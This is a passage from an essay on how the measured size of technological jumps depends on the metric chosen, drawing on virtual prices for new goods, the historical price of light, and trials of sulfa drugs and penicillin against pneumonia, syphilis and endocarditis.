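Researchers can't rank an undefined jump or include it in an average. If they leave out every capability that is the first of its kind, their estimate of how often jumps occur applies only to improvements. Counting each one as an infinite jump would be worse, because almost any invention is the first of its kind if described narrowly enough.

### New goods in price indices

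Economists have a similar problem when they measure inflation. A cost-of-living index compares prices at two dates to work out how much more income people need to be as well off as before. But if a product was on sale only at the later date, it has no earlier price to compare.

Improved versions of existing products are easier to measure than new kinds of product. *Quality Change in the CPI* (Hulten 1997) gives the example of a toothpaste that costs $1.10 and is 10 per cent better than an old one costing $1. A statistician can treat one tube of it as 1.1 tubes of the old toothpaste, so the price for the same quality hasn't changed. This approach doesn't work for something like a videocassette recorder, because no number of earlier products is equivalent to it.

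In 1940, the British economist John Hicks suggested that, for the period before a product existed, statisticians should use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. Economists call this the virtual price, or reservation price. If that price is $2 and the product goes on sale at $1, its arrival counts in the price index as a cut from $2 to $1.

The same idea gives a value for the benefit to consumers, which economists call consumer surplus. Suppose demand rises in a straight line from zero units at $2 to 100 units at $1. At a price of $1, buyers who would have paid almost $2 gain nearly a dollar each, and those who would have paid barely more than $1 gain almost nothing. The average gain is 50 cents per unit, so the total is $50.

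Hicks's method replaces an undefined change with a finite one, at least when the virtual price is finite. But nobody observes a virtual price, because shops don't keep offering goods at prices nobody will pay. Economists have to estimate the demand curve from prices people have faced, then extend it to the price at which sales would stop.

*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applies this to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989. The cereal's average price was $3.48. Hausman estimated a virtual price of $7.14, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval was $4.75. The estimated benefit to American consumers was $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per person, which is surprisingly large for a new flavour of an existing cereal.

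Hausman's data included no prices near $7.14, so the estimate depends on the shape of the demand curve outside the observed range. As a check, Hausman extended the curve in a straight line from the average price. If the true curve bends outwards as prices rise, as economists usually assume, the straight line reaches zero demand at too low a price, so it gives a lower bound. The bound was between about $5.55 and $5.94.

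Another common demand curve assumes a constant elasticity, meaning that each 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by the same percentage. Purchases then shrink as the price rises but never reach zero, so the virtual price is infinite. When Hausman used a model of this kind for the cereal, the estimated benefit to consumers was still finite, but about three times as large as in the main estimate.

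Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, explain how an infinite price can give a finite benefit. Let s be the product's share of total spending and σ its elasticity, which must be above 1. As a share of total spending, the benefit is:

constant elasticity: s / (σ − 1)

straight line from the current price: s / 2σ

At very high prices there are so few buyers that they add little to the total. For a product with 10 per cent of spending, the results are:

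| Elasticity | Virtual price on a straight line | Benefit on a straight line | Benefit with constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% above the current price | 2.5% of spending | 10% of spending |
| 3 | 33% above | 1.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% above | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With constant elasticity, the virtual price is infinite in every row. Measuring the benefit instead of the price avoids this infinity, but the two curves still disagree by a factor of two or more. The gap can be larger in practice. When Diewert and Feenstra analysed sales of frozen juice at a grocery store, a constant-elasticity model gave benefits about six times as large as those from a more flexible model, mainly because the two models also produced different estimates of elasticity.

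Measuring the jump in years of progress would leave the same uncertainty. Suppose cereal prices, adjusted for quality, had been falling by 2 per cent a year. A fall from $7.14 to $3.48 would equal about 36 years of progress, and a fall from the lower bound of $5.55 would equal about 23. With constant elasticity, the jump would again be infinite.

Hausman's estimate also has a problem within the observed range. To measure how buyers respond to price, an economist needs price changes caused by costs, not by demand. Hausman assumed that when prices in different cities moved together, changes in cost were the reason. In a comment published with Hausman's chapter, the economist Timothy Bresnahan objected that a national advertising campaign could raise demand and prices in every city at once. Buyers would then seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the method would overstate the benefit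 of the new cereal.

Hausman separately reduced the estimate to $66.8 million a year because the new cereal let General Mills charge more for its other kinds of Cheerios. This correction is small compared with the effect of choosing a different demand curve.

A virtual price is probably even harder to estimate for a major invention. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios had close substitutes, and its estimated virtual price was only about twice its actual price. The virtual price of the first telegram to America, or of the first effective treatment for a fatal disease, could be so far above anything people have paid that the data would hardly constrain the estimate.

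### The price of light

The American economist William Nordhaus avoided virtual prices by measuring light, which is what people buy lamps for. He used it in 1994 to show how standard statistics understate economic progress, according to AIER, an American economic research institute. A lumen is a unit of the visible light a source gives out, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives 860 lumens, so it produces 1,000 lumen-hours in about 70 minutes.

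An electric bulb has no earlier trend if the metric is the price of electric bulbs. If the metric is the price of a lumen-hour, it competes with every candle and oil lamp before it. This is the same move as comparing a telegraph cable with a ship. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reproduces Nordhaus's figures for efficiency, which is one of the main influences on the price:

| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
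|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

With a shared metric, we can do the usual calculation. Filament bulbs improved by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1883 and 1990. At that rate, getting from 14.2 to 68.3 lumens per watt takes about 99 years, so the fluorescent bulb seems to be a jump of about 97 years. But missing records can create a jump like this. Fluorescent tubes had been on sale since the 1930s, and including them would make the 1992 advance much smaller.

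Efficiency alone leaves out the cost of fuel and equipment, so Nordhaus also estimated how long people had to work to obtain light. In the Stone Age, 1,000 lumen-hours took about 58 hours of labour, mostly spent gathering wood. By 1800, the same amount of light took about five hours. In an interview broadcast by the American public radio station WFDD, Nordhaus said that improvements were very modest from Babylonian times until around 1800, when the pace changed enormously. Costa (2001) notes that the largest price changes after 1800 in Nordhaus's estimates came between 1860 and 1950.

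British records support the general picture. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimate that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, an average fall of about 4 per cent a year. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which draws on their work and a later update, puts the price of a million lumen-hours at about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in year-2000 pounds.

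The price of a lumen-hour is a good metric for the cost of light, but a less reliable one for how much better off people are. It leaves out smoke, the danger of fire and the work of trimming wicks, so it probably understates the advantages of electric light. It can also overstate the benefit of cheaper light, because it treats every lumen-hour as equally valuable. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, but the last few lumen-hours of an evening may light an empty corridor, which is worth less than being able to read or cook after dark.

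The main dispute is over how far the example of light applies to other goods. By official figures, American real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by a factor of 13 to 18 between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus considered the possibility that official price indices had overstated inflation throughout that time. Real wages would have risen about 40-fold if the overstatement was 0.5 percentage points a year, and about 190-fold if it was 1.4 points.

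Discussing the work at a conference, Hulten argued that the larger figure was implausible. Gordon (2021), in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, restates the argument with new numbers. If real incomes rose 190-fold, the median household in 1800 had $143 a year in 1992 prices, or 39 cents a day. That would buy 1.3 pounds of potatoes for the whole household and leave nothing for clothes or housing. Extending the same error back to 1569, when the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, would leave a household with 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day, yet the townspeople in his paintings often look well fed and well dressed.

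Gordon concludes that the official index must have understated price rises for some other important goods, and clothing seems to be one of them. Between 1914 and 1993, the official index for clothing rose 7.6-fold, while the price of the median dress in the catalogue of the American retailer Sears rose 32.7-fold. Gordon found that the quality of the dresses had hardly changed, so better quality can't explain the gap. Lowering the official inflation rate to fit the lamp data would therefore make the figures for dresses even less accurate.

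## Measuring a new drug in the patient: cure rate, case fatality and completed treatment

A disease has a death rate even when nobody can treat it, so even the first drug to work against it can be compared with an earlier value. That makes such a drug easier to measure than the first superconductor. Case fatality, the share of people with a disease who die of it, can be measured with or without a drug. So can the cure rate, the share of patients cured, as long as it includes those who recover on their own. But there are several ways to compare these figures before and after a new drug, and the same drug can look like a small improvement on one and a huge improvement on another.

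### Which antibacterial drug was first

The first effective antibacterial drug could be Salvarsan or Prontosil, depending on which diseases count and how well the drug has to work.

Paul Ehrlich, the German scientist who invented Salvarsan, believed that one dose could clear the bacterium that causes syphilis from the body. Bull (1959), a history of clinical trials, describes an early report on nine patients who each received a single dose. Several improved rapidly, but others did not, and relapses soon showed that patients needed repeated treatment. Doctors later adopted stricter tests of success, including blood tests, changes in the spinal fluid and the relapse rate. Salvarsan was therefore effective from the start if judged by rapid improvement, but a single dose often failed to produce a lasting cure.

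Prontosil has the better claim if the drug must work against several common infections. Gerhard Domagk, of the German firm I. G. Farben, found in 1932 that it saved mice from a lethal infection with streptococcus bacteria, and the firm was selling it by 1935. According to *Drugs That Changed Society*, a review of early antibacterial drugs, the first tests in patients were mostly encouraging, though severe infections responded less well. Later results were better. Bull reports that 8 per cent of patients with puerperal sepsis, an infection that follows childbirth, died when doctors used Prontosil and a related drug, compared with 22 per cent in earlier years at the same hospital.

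Other definitions favour older treatments:

| What counts as an antibacterial | Likely first |
|---|---|
| Any chemical that helps against a bacterial disease | Mercury, for syphilis |
| Any treatment aimed at a particular bacterial disease | Diphtheria serum, 1890s |
| A synthetic drug for one bacterial disease | Salvarsan, 1910 |
| A synthetic drug for several common bacterial infections | Prontosil, 1935 |

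The evidence for mercury is mostly the experience of doctors such as John Pearson, a London surgeon who claimed to have seen it work in at least 20,000 cases. Serum, a preparation of antibodies from the blood of an immunised animal, did well in early tests, though many people would not call it a drug. In one test, 6 of 30 diphtheria patients died, compared with 21 of 32 at the same hospital a year before.

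A researcher who measures deaths doesn't need to settle which drug was first. Prontosil may have been the first drug for puerperal sepsis, but the researcher can still judge it against the earlier death rate of 22 per cent.

### One trial, five measures

Prontosil and similar drugs were disappointing against pneumonia, but sulfapyridine, a later drug in the same family, did much better. Evans and Gaisford (1938) established this in a trial reported in *Treatment of pneumonia with 2-(p-aminobenzene sulphonamido) pyridine*. According to Bull, alternate patients with lobar pneumonia, an infection that fills whole sections of the lung, were given the drug until 100 had received it. The other 100 received ordinary care in colleagues' wards. Evans and Gaisford checked that the two groups were similar in age and sex.

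Eight per cent of the treated patients died, but sources differ on the death rate among the controls. Barclay gives 27 per cent in *A Study of Pneumococcal Pneumonia with Special Reference to Sulphapyridine Treatment*, a Glasgow thesis with data up to March 1939. Bull, writing two decades later, gives 22 per cent. Bull also gives 8 and 22 per cent for puerperal sepsis a few lines earlier, so the second 22 may be a copying error. Barclay's figure seems more likely to be right and is used below unless otherwise stated.

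With 100 patients in each group, the drug raised the number of survivors from 73 to 92 and cut the number of deaths from 27 to 8. There are at least five ways to express this:

| Measure | If 27% of controls died | If 22% of controls died |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with the drug, as a multiple of survival without it | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| Relative fall in deaths | 70% | 64% |
| Difference in case fatality | 19 points | 14 points |
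| Patients treated per life saved | about 5 | about 7 |
| Odds ratio for death | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The odds of death are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. They were 27/73, or about 0.37, without the drug and 8/92, or about 0.09, with it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the odds ratio of 0.24.

"Survival rose by 26 per cent" sounds much less impressive than "deaths fell by 70 per cent", but both describe the same 19 lives saved. Most patients survived without the new drug, so even a perfect one would have raised survival by only 37 per cent.

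The relative fall in deaths has the opposite problem, because it ignores how dangerous the disease was. If a drug cuts deaths by 70 per cent in a disease that kills 1 per cent of patients, doctors have to treat about 140 people to save one. Barclay points out that a trial in such a disease, for example scarlet fever, would also need far more patients to give a clear answer. Two Scottish doctors who tested Prontosil on erysipelas, a skin infection, recorded how long the infection spread and how long the fever lasted, because too few patients died for deaths to be a useful measure.

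Chance could account for part of the 19-point difference in the pneumonia trial. With 100 patients in each group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9 to 29 points. At the low end, doctors would treat about 11 patients to save one life, and at the high end about 3. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the drug saved lives, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Allocating patients alternately is meant to stop doctors from choosing healthier patients for the new drug, but a doctor who knows which treatment comes next could still influence who receives it. The controls were also in separate wards, so any difference in nursing could affect the result. However, Bull notes that mortality in the control group was similar to mortality at other hospitals and to earlier mortality at the same hospital, so the controls probably weren't unusually unlucky.

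Doctors sometimes refuse to let a rule decide which patients get a new drug. In a wartime trial of penicillin for wounds, surgeons were unwilling to withhold it from the more seriously injured. The patients on penicillin still did better, but a weaker drug might have looked useless because more of the serious cases received it.

### Which patients, and which signs of recovery

Barclay, a resident physician at Knightswood Hospital in Glasgow, got less dramatic results. The hospital offered sulfapyridine to every patient because Evans and Gaisford's findings had been so striking. Barclay therefore compared 90 patients who received it with 67 from earlier in 1938. The death rate fell from 25.4 per cent to 13.3 per cent. The difference of 12.1 percentage points was 1.93 times its standard error, just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

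But more of the treated patients had a deadlier type of pneumonia. Doctors sort pneumococci, the bacteria responsible, into numbered types. Over six years at Knightswood, type III had killed 66 per cent of the patients who had it, and type I 7.5 per cent. Twelve of the 90 patients on sulfapyridine had type III, compared with one of the 67 controls. Using the hospital's usual death rate for each type, Barclay would have expected about 28 per cent of the treated group and 20 per cent of the controls to die. Adjusting for this raises the relative fall in deaths from 48 per cent to about 62 per cent, much closer to Evans and Gaisford's 70.

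A low death rate can likewise mean that the patients weren't very ill. Barclay cited a summary of 1,991 published cases in which only 5.5 per cent of patients on sulfapyridine died, and suspected that very low rates occurred because there were no severe infections. It would be a mistake to treat 5.5 per cent as a new record for pneumonia treatment without knowing who the patients were.

Sulfapyridine would have looked even better if judged by fever, because patients' temperatures returned to normal almost at once. But Barclay found no apparent difference in temperature between those who recovered and those who died, and some patients were delirious for days with a normal temperature. In 48 per cent of cases the lungs cleared slowly, taking up to three weeks after the fever had gone. In AI Impacts' terms, a normal temperature is a feature, while survival is much closer to the purpose of treatment.

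### Comparing sulfapyridine with serum

None of this gives the size of a jump in years. That requires a value at each date, and the five measures in the table of results only compare one treatment with another. The simplest solution is to track case fatality under the best available treatment, using trials to estimate how much each new treatment changed it.

Before sulfapyridine, serum was the main treatment aimed at the pneumococcus. In large American trials, it reduced deaths from most types of pneumococcus but made almost no difference to deaths from type III. Barclay wrote that British doctors had not confirmed the American results. Among Barclay's controls, 6 of the 28 patients who received serum died (21.4 per cent), compared with 11 of the 39 who did not (28.2 per cent). A difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance, and the serum patients were also younger.

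To see what jump these figures might imply, suppose serum did help. Researchers had identified the three main types of pneumococcus by 1913, which made it possible to match a serum to the patient's infection. Suppose case fatality then fell steadily from 27 per cent in 1913 to 21 per cent in 1938, when sulfapyridine cut it to 8 per cent. The size of the jump depends on what "steadily" means:

| What stays the same each year | Size of the jump |
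|---|---|
| Percentage rise in survival | 48 years |
| Points taken off case fatality | 54 years |
| Percentage fall in the odds of death | 85 years |
| Percentage fall in case fatality | 96 years |

The row for odds is based on a straight-line trend in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. All four jumps are moderate by AI Impacts' definition, but the largest is twice the smallest.

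The size of the jump depends even more on how well serum worked than on the scale. If serum had brought case fatality down to 15 per cent by 1938, the jump would equal only 13 to 27 years of progress at the previous rate. If serum had achieved nothing, the previous rate would be zero and the jump would have no finite size. Barclay's data are consistent with either possibility.

A hospital's annual records can be very noisy, so they are not a reliable way around this problem. At Knightswood, case fatality was 11 per cent in 1935, 25 per cent in 1936 and 46 per cent in 1937, all before sulfapyridine arrived. Barclay calculated that the mix of bacterial types explained almost none of the rise between 1935 and 1936. If the hospital had introduced a useless drug in 1935, doctors might have credited it with that year's low case fatality. With so much variation, a fall to 8 per cent in 1938 would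 not have been a robust jump, even though the controlled trial gives good evidence that sulfapyridine worked.

### Counting patients who stop treatment

Pneumonia patients took sulfapyridine in hospital, but syphilis patients had to keep coming back for weeks of injections with an arsenic drug that could kill them. Many quit before finishing, so the arsenic drug's cure rate depends heavily on whether it includes them.

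Grace found that the treatments in use before penicillin were successful in about 90 per cent of patients who took them, and that penicillin did not seem to do better at first. But in the only paper Grace found with figures on the subject, about three quarters of patients stopped a course of arsenic and bismuth before receiving the minimum curative dose. With penicillin, almost everyone received enough. If nobody who stopped early was cured, the results were roughly:

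| | Older drugs | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received a curative dose | 25% | nearly 100% |
| Cure rate among those who did | 90% | about 90% |
| Cure rate among all who were offered treatment | 22.5% | about 90% |

Penicillin therefore did not improve the cure rate among patients who finished treatment, but it quadrupled the rate among those offered treatment.

Both metrics are legitimate. A chemist who wants to know how well a drug kills the bacterium will care mainly about patients who received enough of it, while a doctor deciding what to prescribe should care about everyone who might be prescribed it. Counting only patients who finish treatment can also hide a drug's side effects. Grace suggests that some patients may have stopped because the side effects became too severe. If so, counting them as failures is fair to the older drugs, whose toxicity was part of the problem.

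Grace guessed that penicillin might be worth "at least thirty years of progress, and perhaps much more" on the broader metric. That guess was for the case where penicillin really had treated four times as many patients, both treatments cured most of those who took them, many patients would otherwise have died, and there had been little progress since Salvarsan. Thirty years is roughly the time between Salvarsan and penicillin.

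On a linear trend, the guess looks cautious. Suppose the cure rate among those offered treatment rose from zero in 1910 to 22.5 per cent in 1940. That is 0.75 percentage points a year, so penicillin's gain of 67.5 points would equal 90 years of progress at that rate. If the cure rate in 1910 was above zero, the earlier progress would be slower and the jump bigger.

On an exponential trend, however, the gain could be worth less than thirty years. If the cure rate had grown from 5 per cent to 22.5 per cent over the same period, quadrupling it to 90 per cent would take only about 28 years. An exponential trend is a poor fit for a cure rate, because it would pass 100 per cent around 1970. A linear trend in log odds never reaches 100 per cent, and it gives about 60 years for the same figures.

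The data are a bigger problem than the choice of scale. Untreated syphilis killed between 8 and 58 per cent of people, yet many patients had apparently abandoned treatment. This confused Grace, who took it as a sign of having got something wrong. An incomplete course may still have cured some patients. If it cured a third of those who stopped early, the older drugs would have cured 47.5 per cent of everyone offered treatment, and penicillin would have less than doubled the cure rate.

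The wide range of death rates among untreated patients also makes it hard to convert cures into lives saved. If uncured patients died at the same rate as untreated ones, penicillin would save about 5 more lives than the older drugs per 100 people offered treatment at the low end of that range, and about 39 more at the high end.

### A disease that was almost always fatal

Bacterial endocarditis shows a much clearer step. It is an infection of the heart valves, usually ones with earlier damage, and doctors used to consider the slower, subacute form fatal. Hektoen International, a medical history journal, describes the case of Alfred Reinhart, a physician who had rheumatic fever as a child. In 1931 Reinhart noticed small red spots on his wrist, recognised the disease, and correctly predicted that he would die within six months.

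The same journal puts the cure rate at only 4 to 6 per cent with sulfonamides, the family of drugs that includes sulfapyridine, and at about 70 per cent in early studies of penicillin. Ernstene, McGarvey and Ecker, in *The Prophylaxis of Subacute Bacterial Endocarditis*, put it at 75 per cent or more with penicillin and other antibiotics. Taking 5 per cent before penicillin and 70 per cent after it, the comparison with sulfapyridine for pneumonia is:

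| | Pneumonia, sulfapyridine | Endocarditis, penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, before and after | 73% and 92% | 5% and 70% |
| Recoveries, as a multiple of the earlier share | 1.26 | 14 |
| Relative fall in failures | 70% | 68% |
| Difference | 19 points | 65 points |
| Patients treated per extra recovery | about 5 | about 1.5 |
| Odds ratio for failure | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The two drugs reduced failures by about the same proportion, counting a death from pneumonia or an uncured case of endocarditis as a failure. On every other measure, penicillin's effect on endocarditis was much larger than the other drug's effect on pneumonia. The cure rate shows the jump most clearly because almost no one with endocarditis was cured before penicillin, whereas most people with pneumonia recovered without the drug.

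Such a large effect also made it easier to do without a control group. Bull describes a trial in which fourteen centres gave penicillin to all their endocarditis patients, because the outlook without it was uniformly bad. This let them use the whole trial to compare doses. At first every patient received 5 million units in total, over courses of different lengths. Longer courses cured more patients, so the centres then gave everyone a long course and varied the daily dose. Even then, the best dose seemed to lie outside the range they had tried. The final report, *Penicillin in subacute bacterial endocarditis* (1948), covered 269 patients.

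The first cure rate for a new drug may reflect a poor dose, so learning how to dose the drug affects the size of the jump. A researcher should date each result and avoid crediting the drug's first year with cures that became possible only later.

"Cured" can mean that the infection cleared, that the patient survived it or that the patient returned to good health, and these are different metrics. In 1945 doctors in New York used penicillin to clear the bacteria from the blood of seven patients with endocarditis, but two later developed severe heart failure and one died. Ernstene and colleagues also warned that serious or fatal heart failure could develop during treatment or within weeks of its end. Penicillin therefore probably did better at clearing the infection than at keeping patients alive or restoring their health.

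Even with such a clear step, its size in years is almost arbitrary. The first reports on sulfonamides for endocarditis came in 1939. If the cure rate had risen in a straight line from zero in 1931 to 5 per cent in 1939, reaching 70 per cent in 1945 would be a jump of 98 years. If the line started from zero in 1900, the jump would be about 500 years. Neither starting date is better justified, so reporting the two cure rates and leaving the number of years undefined is more informative.

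## Measuring a new drug in the population: deaths, cost and speed

Population mortality, the number of deaths from a disease per 100,000 people per year, includes deaths among patients whom a new drug has not yet reached. It therefore tends to fall over several years, even if the drug was a sudden improvement for each patient who received it.

### How a step becomes a slope

If patients either recover or die within the year they fall ill, the effect of a new treatment on mortality is:

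mortality = incidence × [coverage × new case fatality + (1 − coverage) × old case fatality]

Incidence is the number of new cases per 100,000 people per year, and coverage is the share of patients who receive the new treatment.

In an invented example, a disease has 100 cases per 100,000 people each year, and mortality has been falling by 0.5 deaths per 100,000 a year. A new drug then cuts case fatality from 27 to 8 per cent, as sulfapyridine did in the pneumonia trial, and the share of patients who receive it rises by ten percentage points a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, only the drug changes mortality after its introduction.

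Mortality starts at 27%. After one year, a tenth of patients take the drug and have a mortality of 8%, while the rest remain at 27%, so overall mortality is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 27% = 25.1%. That fall of 1.9 percentage points would have taken 3.8 years at the old rate, so mortality is 2.8 years ahead of the old trend. It keeps falling by 1.9 points a year until it reaches 8%, and no single year comes close to the ten-year minimum for a jump.

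If every patient had received the drug in the first year, mortality would have been 37 years ahead of trend. A ten-year jump would have required coverage to rise by about 29 percentage points in one year. A large jump was impossible on this metric, because even preventing all 27 deaths at once would have put mortality only 53 years ahead.

Coverage can start very low. According to AI Impacts, the first patient to receive American-made penicillin, in March 1942, used half the country's supply, and by June there was enough for ten people. By 1945, American output had passed 646 billion units a year. The first syphilis patients received 1.2 million units each, so a year's output could have treated about 540,000 people at that dose. That is more than the number of new syphilis infections in the United States in the 1930s, which Cleveland Clinic's *syphilis 100 years later* puts at almost half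 a million a year. But coverage was probably still far from complete in 1945, since soldiers and patients with other infections also needed penicillin, and some later courses for syphilis used four times as much.

The formula also assumes that the drug stays equally effective as coverage grows. A 1962 review quoted by AI Impacts suggests that penicillin became less effective against syphilis as its use grew. Before May 1944, 85 per cent of American syphilis patients had clear blood tests 11 months after treatment, but the figure later fell to 60 per cent.

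### Reading the same record once a decade

The size of the jump in the invented example depends on how often someone reads the figures:

| Years between readings | Fall in mortality | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.6 years |
| 5 | 9.5 | 14 years |
| 10 | 19 | 28 years |
| 20 | 19 | 18 years |

The same decline counts as a moderate jump if the readings are at least four years apart. The figure shrinks again if they are twenty years apart, because mortality stops falling once the drug reaches everyone, after ten years.

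Sparse records can create very large jumps in this way. AI Impacts studied book production in western Europe using figures taken every fifty or a hundred years. It found that output had been doubling every 104 years, and that the doubling time dropped to 43 years shortly after the printing press was invented. Suppose the growth rate changed exactly at one reading and output then grew smoothly. A reading taken a century later would be 142 years ahead of the old trend, which is a large jump, but a reading taken one year later would be only 1.4 years ahead.

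Averages over long periods can also hide when a decline began. *Parapneumonic Empyema Deaths during Past Century, Utah* reports average death rates by decade for empyema, a build-up of pus around the lungs that can follow pneumonia. The decline was clearest in the 1930s, and the paper links it to the arrival of sulfa drugs such as Prontosil and sulfapyridine. But these drugs reached the United States only around 1937, so most of that decade's average comes from years without them. Annual figures would show whether deaths were already falling before then, though they would be noisier, especially in a state with a small population.

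### Deaths from syphilis

American deaths from syphilis eventually fell by 98 per cent, but Grace found that the decline came from modest improvements every year for decades. If it had taken thirty years at a constant rate, for example, deaths would have fallen by about 12 per cent a year.

AI Impacts later found that deaths were never more than five years ahead of their earlier trend. They were furthest ahead in about 1940, before doctors could prescribe penicillin. Reported cases fell by about 80 per cent in the fifteen years after 1941. The biggest annual change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress at the earlier rate, which was based on just three years of data.

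Penicillin can't have caused the decline around 1940. The only other explanation AI Impacts knew of was a national campaign of public education, blood tests and a network of clinics, which US Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938. The researchers found the timing strange and thought they might have misunderstood something. In terms of the formula, such a campaign could reduce mortality without any new drug by lowering incidence and getting more patients onto the older drugs.

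The formula also fits syphilis poorly because deaths from the disease usually come many years after infection. Curing a newly infected patient in 1944 might have prevented a death in the 1960s. So the smooth record of deaths is good evidence that mortality did not drop suddenly, but weak evidence about how much better penicillin was than arsenic.

### Sulfa drugs and breaks in the trend

A record with no jump in level may still have a break in slope, meaning a lasting change in how fast it rises or falls. Economists often look for both with an equation like this:

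log of mortality = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × t

Here t is the number of years since the drug arrived, negative before then, and D is 0 before the drug arrived and 1 afterwards. The earlier slope is b, the immediate jump in level is c, and the change in slope is d. A drug that spreads gradually should mainly affect d.

Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, studied American deaths from several diseases for which sulfa drugs were the first effective treatment. They found that mortality trends broke after 1937, following the drugs' arrival. They also compared the change in mortality from these diseases with the change for diseases the drugs could not treat, such as tuberculosis. Subtracting the second change from the first, a method called difference-in-differences, helps remove the effects of anything that reduced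 deaths from both kinds of disease, such as better food.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deaths from a disease the drug treats fell by 35 per cent, while deaths from tuberculosis, which it does not treat, fell by 10 per cent. Without the drug, deaths from the treatable disease would presumably also have fallen by 10 per cent, to 90 per cent of their earlier level. They actually fell to 65 per cent, so the drug's estimated effect is a 28 per cent reduction in deaths (1 − 65/90).

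For the years 1937 to 1943, the study's estimates of what sulfa drugs achieved were:

| Cause of death | Fall in mortality due to sulfa drugs |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 24 to 36% |
| Pneumonia | 17 to 32% |
| Scarlet fever | 52 to 65% |
| All causes together | 2 to 3% |

The national fall in pneumonia deaths, 17 to 32 per cent, was much smaller than the 70 per cent fall in Evans and Gaisford's trial of sulfapyridine. If incidence stayed constant and the drug worked as well everywhere as in the trial, about 24 to 46 per cent of patients received it. True coverage may have been higher, because the national figures include kinds of pneumonia that sulfapyridine could not treat. Differences in access may also explain why Jayachandran and colleagues found that white Americans benefited more than black Americans.

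Whether declines like these count as jumps depends heavily on the earlier trend, which makes deaths in childbirth hard to judge. *Maternal, fetal and neonatal mortality* reports 500 to 1,000 such deaths per 100,000 births in richer countries until about 1935, and says the rate in many of these countries had hardly changed for hundreds of years. When the trend is this flat, almost any sustained improvement looks enormous if measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. In such cases, it seems better to report the break in slope and the percentage of deaths prevented.

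The same paper lists other reasons for the decline, including care during pregnancy, hospital births, blood transfusion, and drugs that make the womb contract. Comparing childbirth with tuberculosis doesn't remove their effects, since they would not have helped tuberculosis patients. The range of the estimates is wide, but it may not account for these effects.

A drug's effect looks smaller on a broader metric. Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that sulfa drugs added 0.4 to 0.7 years to American life expectancy. If life expectancy had been rising by a third of a year annually, the gain would equal only one or two years of progress. Penicillin's effect on syphilis would be even harder to see in life expectancy. Grace didn't look for it there because syphilis was never common enough for its sudden disappearance to produce a visible change.

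### When survival improves but deaths do not fall

To judge treatment separately from incidence, researchers can look at survival instead of population mortality. For cancer, the usual metric is five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. But that share depends on whom doctors diagnose and when.

Suppose someone will die of cancer in 2010 whatever doctors do. The patient survives for three years if diagnosed in 2007, but for six if diagnosed in 2004, and then counts as a success. *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* calls this lead time bias. Earlier detection lengthens the time a person knows about the disease, but doesn't necessarily lengthen their life.

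Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which doctors call overdiagnosis. These patients survive, so they raise average survival. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* criticises a British health service target for this reason. The target was for 55,000 more people a year to survive for five years, and better diagnosis could help to meet it without preventing any deaths.

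*Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) compared changes in survival and mortality across types of tumour. If better treatment were the main reason for rising survival, mortality should have fallen most where survival rose most. The correlation between the two changes was 0.00, according to a reply by the economist Lichtenberg, while the correlation between changes in survival and incidence was 0.49. Welch and colleagues concluded that rising survival should not be taken as evidence of better prevention, screening or treatment.

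Lichtenberg objected that they had not controlled for incidence, which affects mortality. After controlling for it in American and Australian data, Lichtenberg found a highly significant correlation between changes in survival and changes in mortality. Maruvka and colleagues (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, reached a similar result by dividing mortality by incidence.

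It is hard to tell from diagnoses and deaths alone whether treatment has improved. Suppose 100 people per 100,000 are diagnosed with a cancer each year and 60 die of it. Later there are 150 diagnoses and still 60 deaths, so survival has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. The totals would be the same if doctors had found 50 harmless tumours and treatment had not improved, or if the cancer had really become more common and better treatment had prevented 30 deaths.

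Dividing deaths by diagnoses can't distinguish these explanations, because the result is 40 per cent under both. Maruvka and colleagues acknowledged that overdiagnosis could affect their measure, so they repeated the analysis using only cancers whose incidence had not risen. Changes in survival still tracked changes in the ratio of mortality to incidence. This answers the objection better than the overall correlation does, but only for those cancers.

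Lead time matters less for pneumonia, which usually ends in recovery or death within weeks. But overdiagnosis, or finding more mild cases, can make any antibacterial look better. If a hospital starts testing everyone with a cough, its case fatality will probably fall even if treatment doesn't change. Population mortality avoids this problem as long as doctors record causes of death consistently.

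### What treatment costs the patient

Penicillin's main advantage for syphilis patients was probably its lower inclusive cost. Grace guessed that the improvement might equal a few decades of earlier progress, which is compatible with what AI Impacts later guessed, that there was no large jump.

Counting side effects and lost time as well as price can reverse the result. Here is an invented comparison:

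| Cost of one course | Older drug | New drug |
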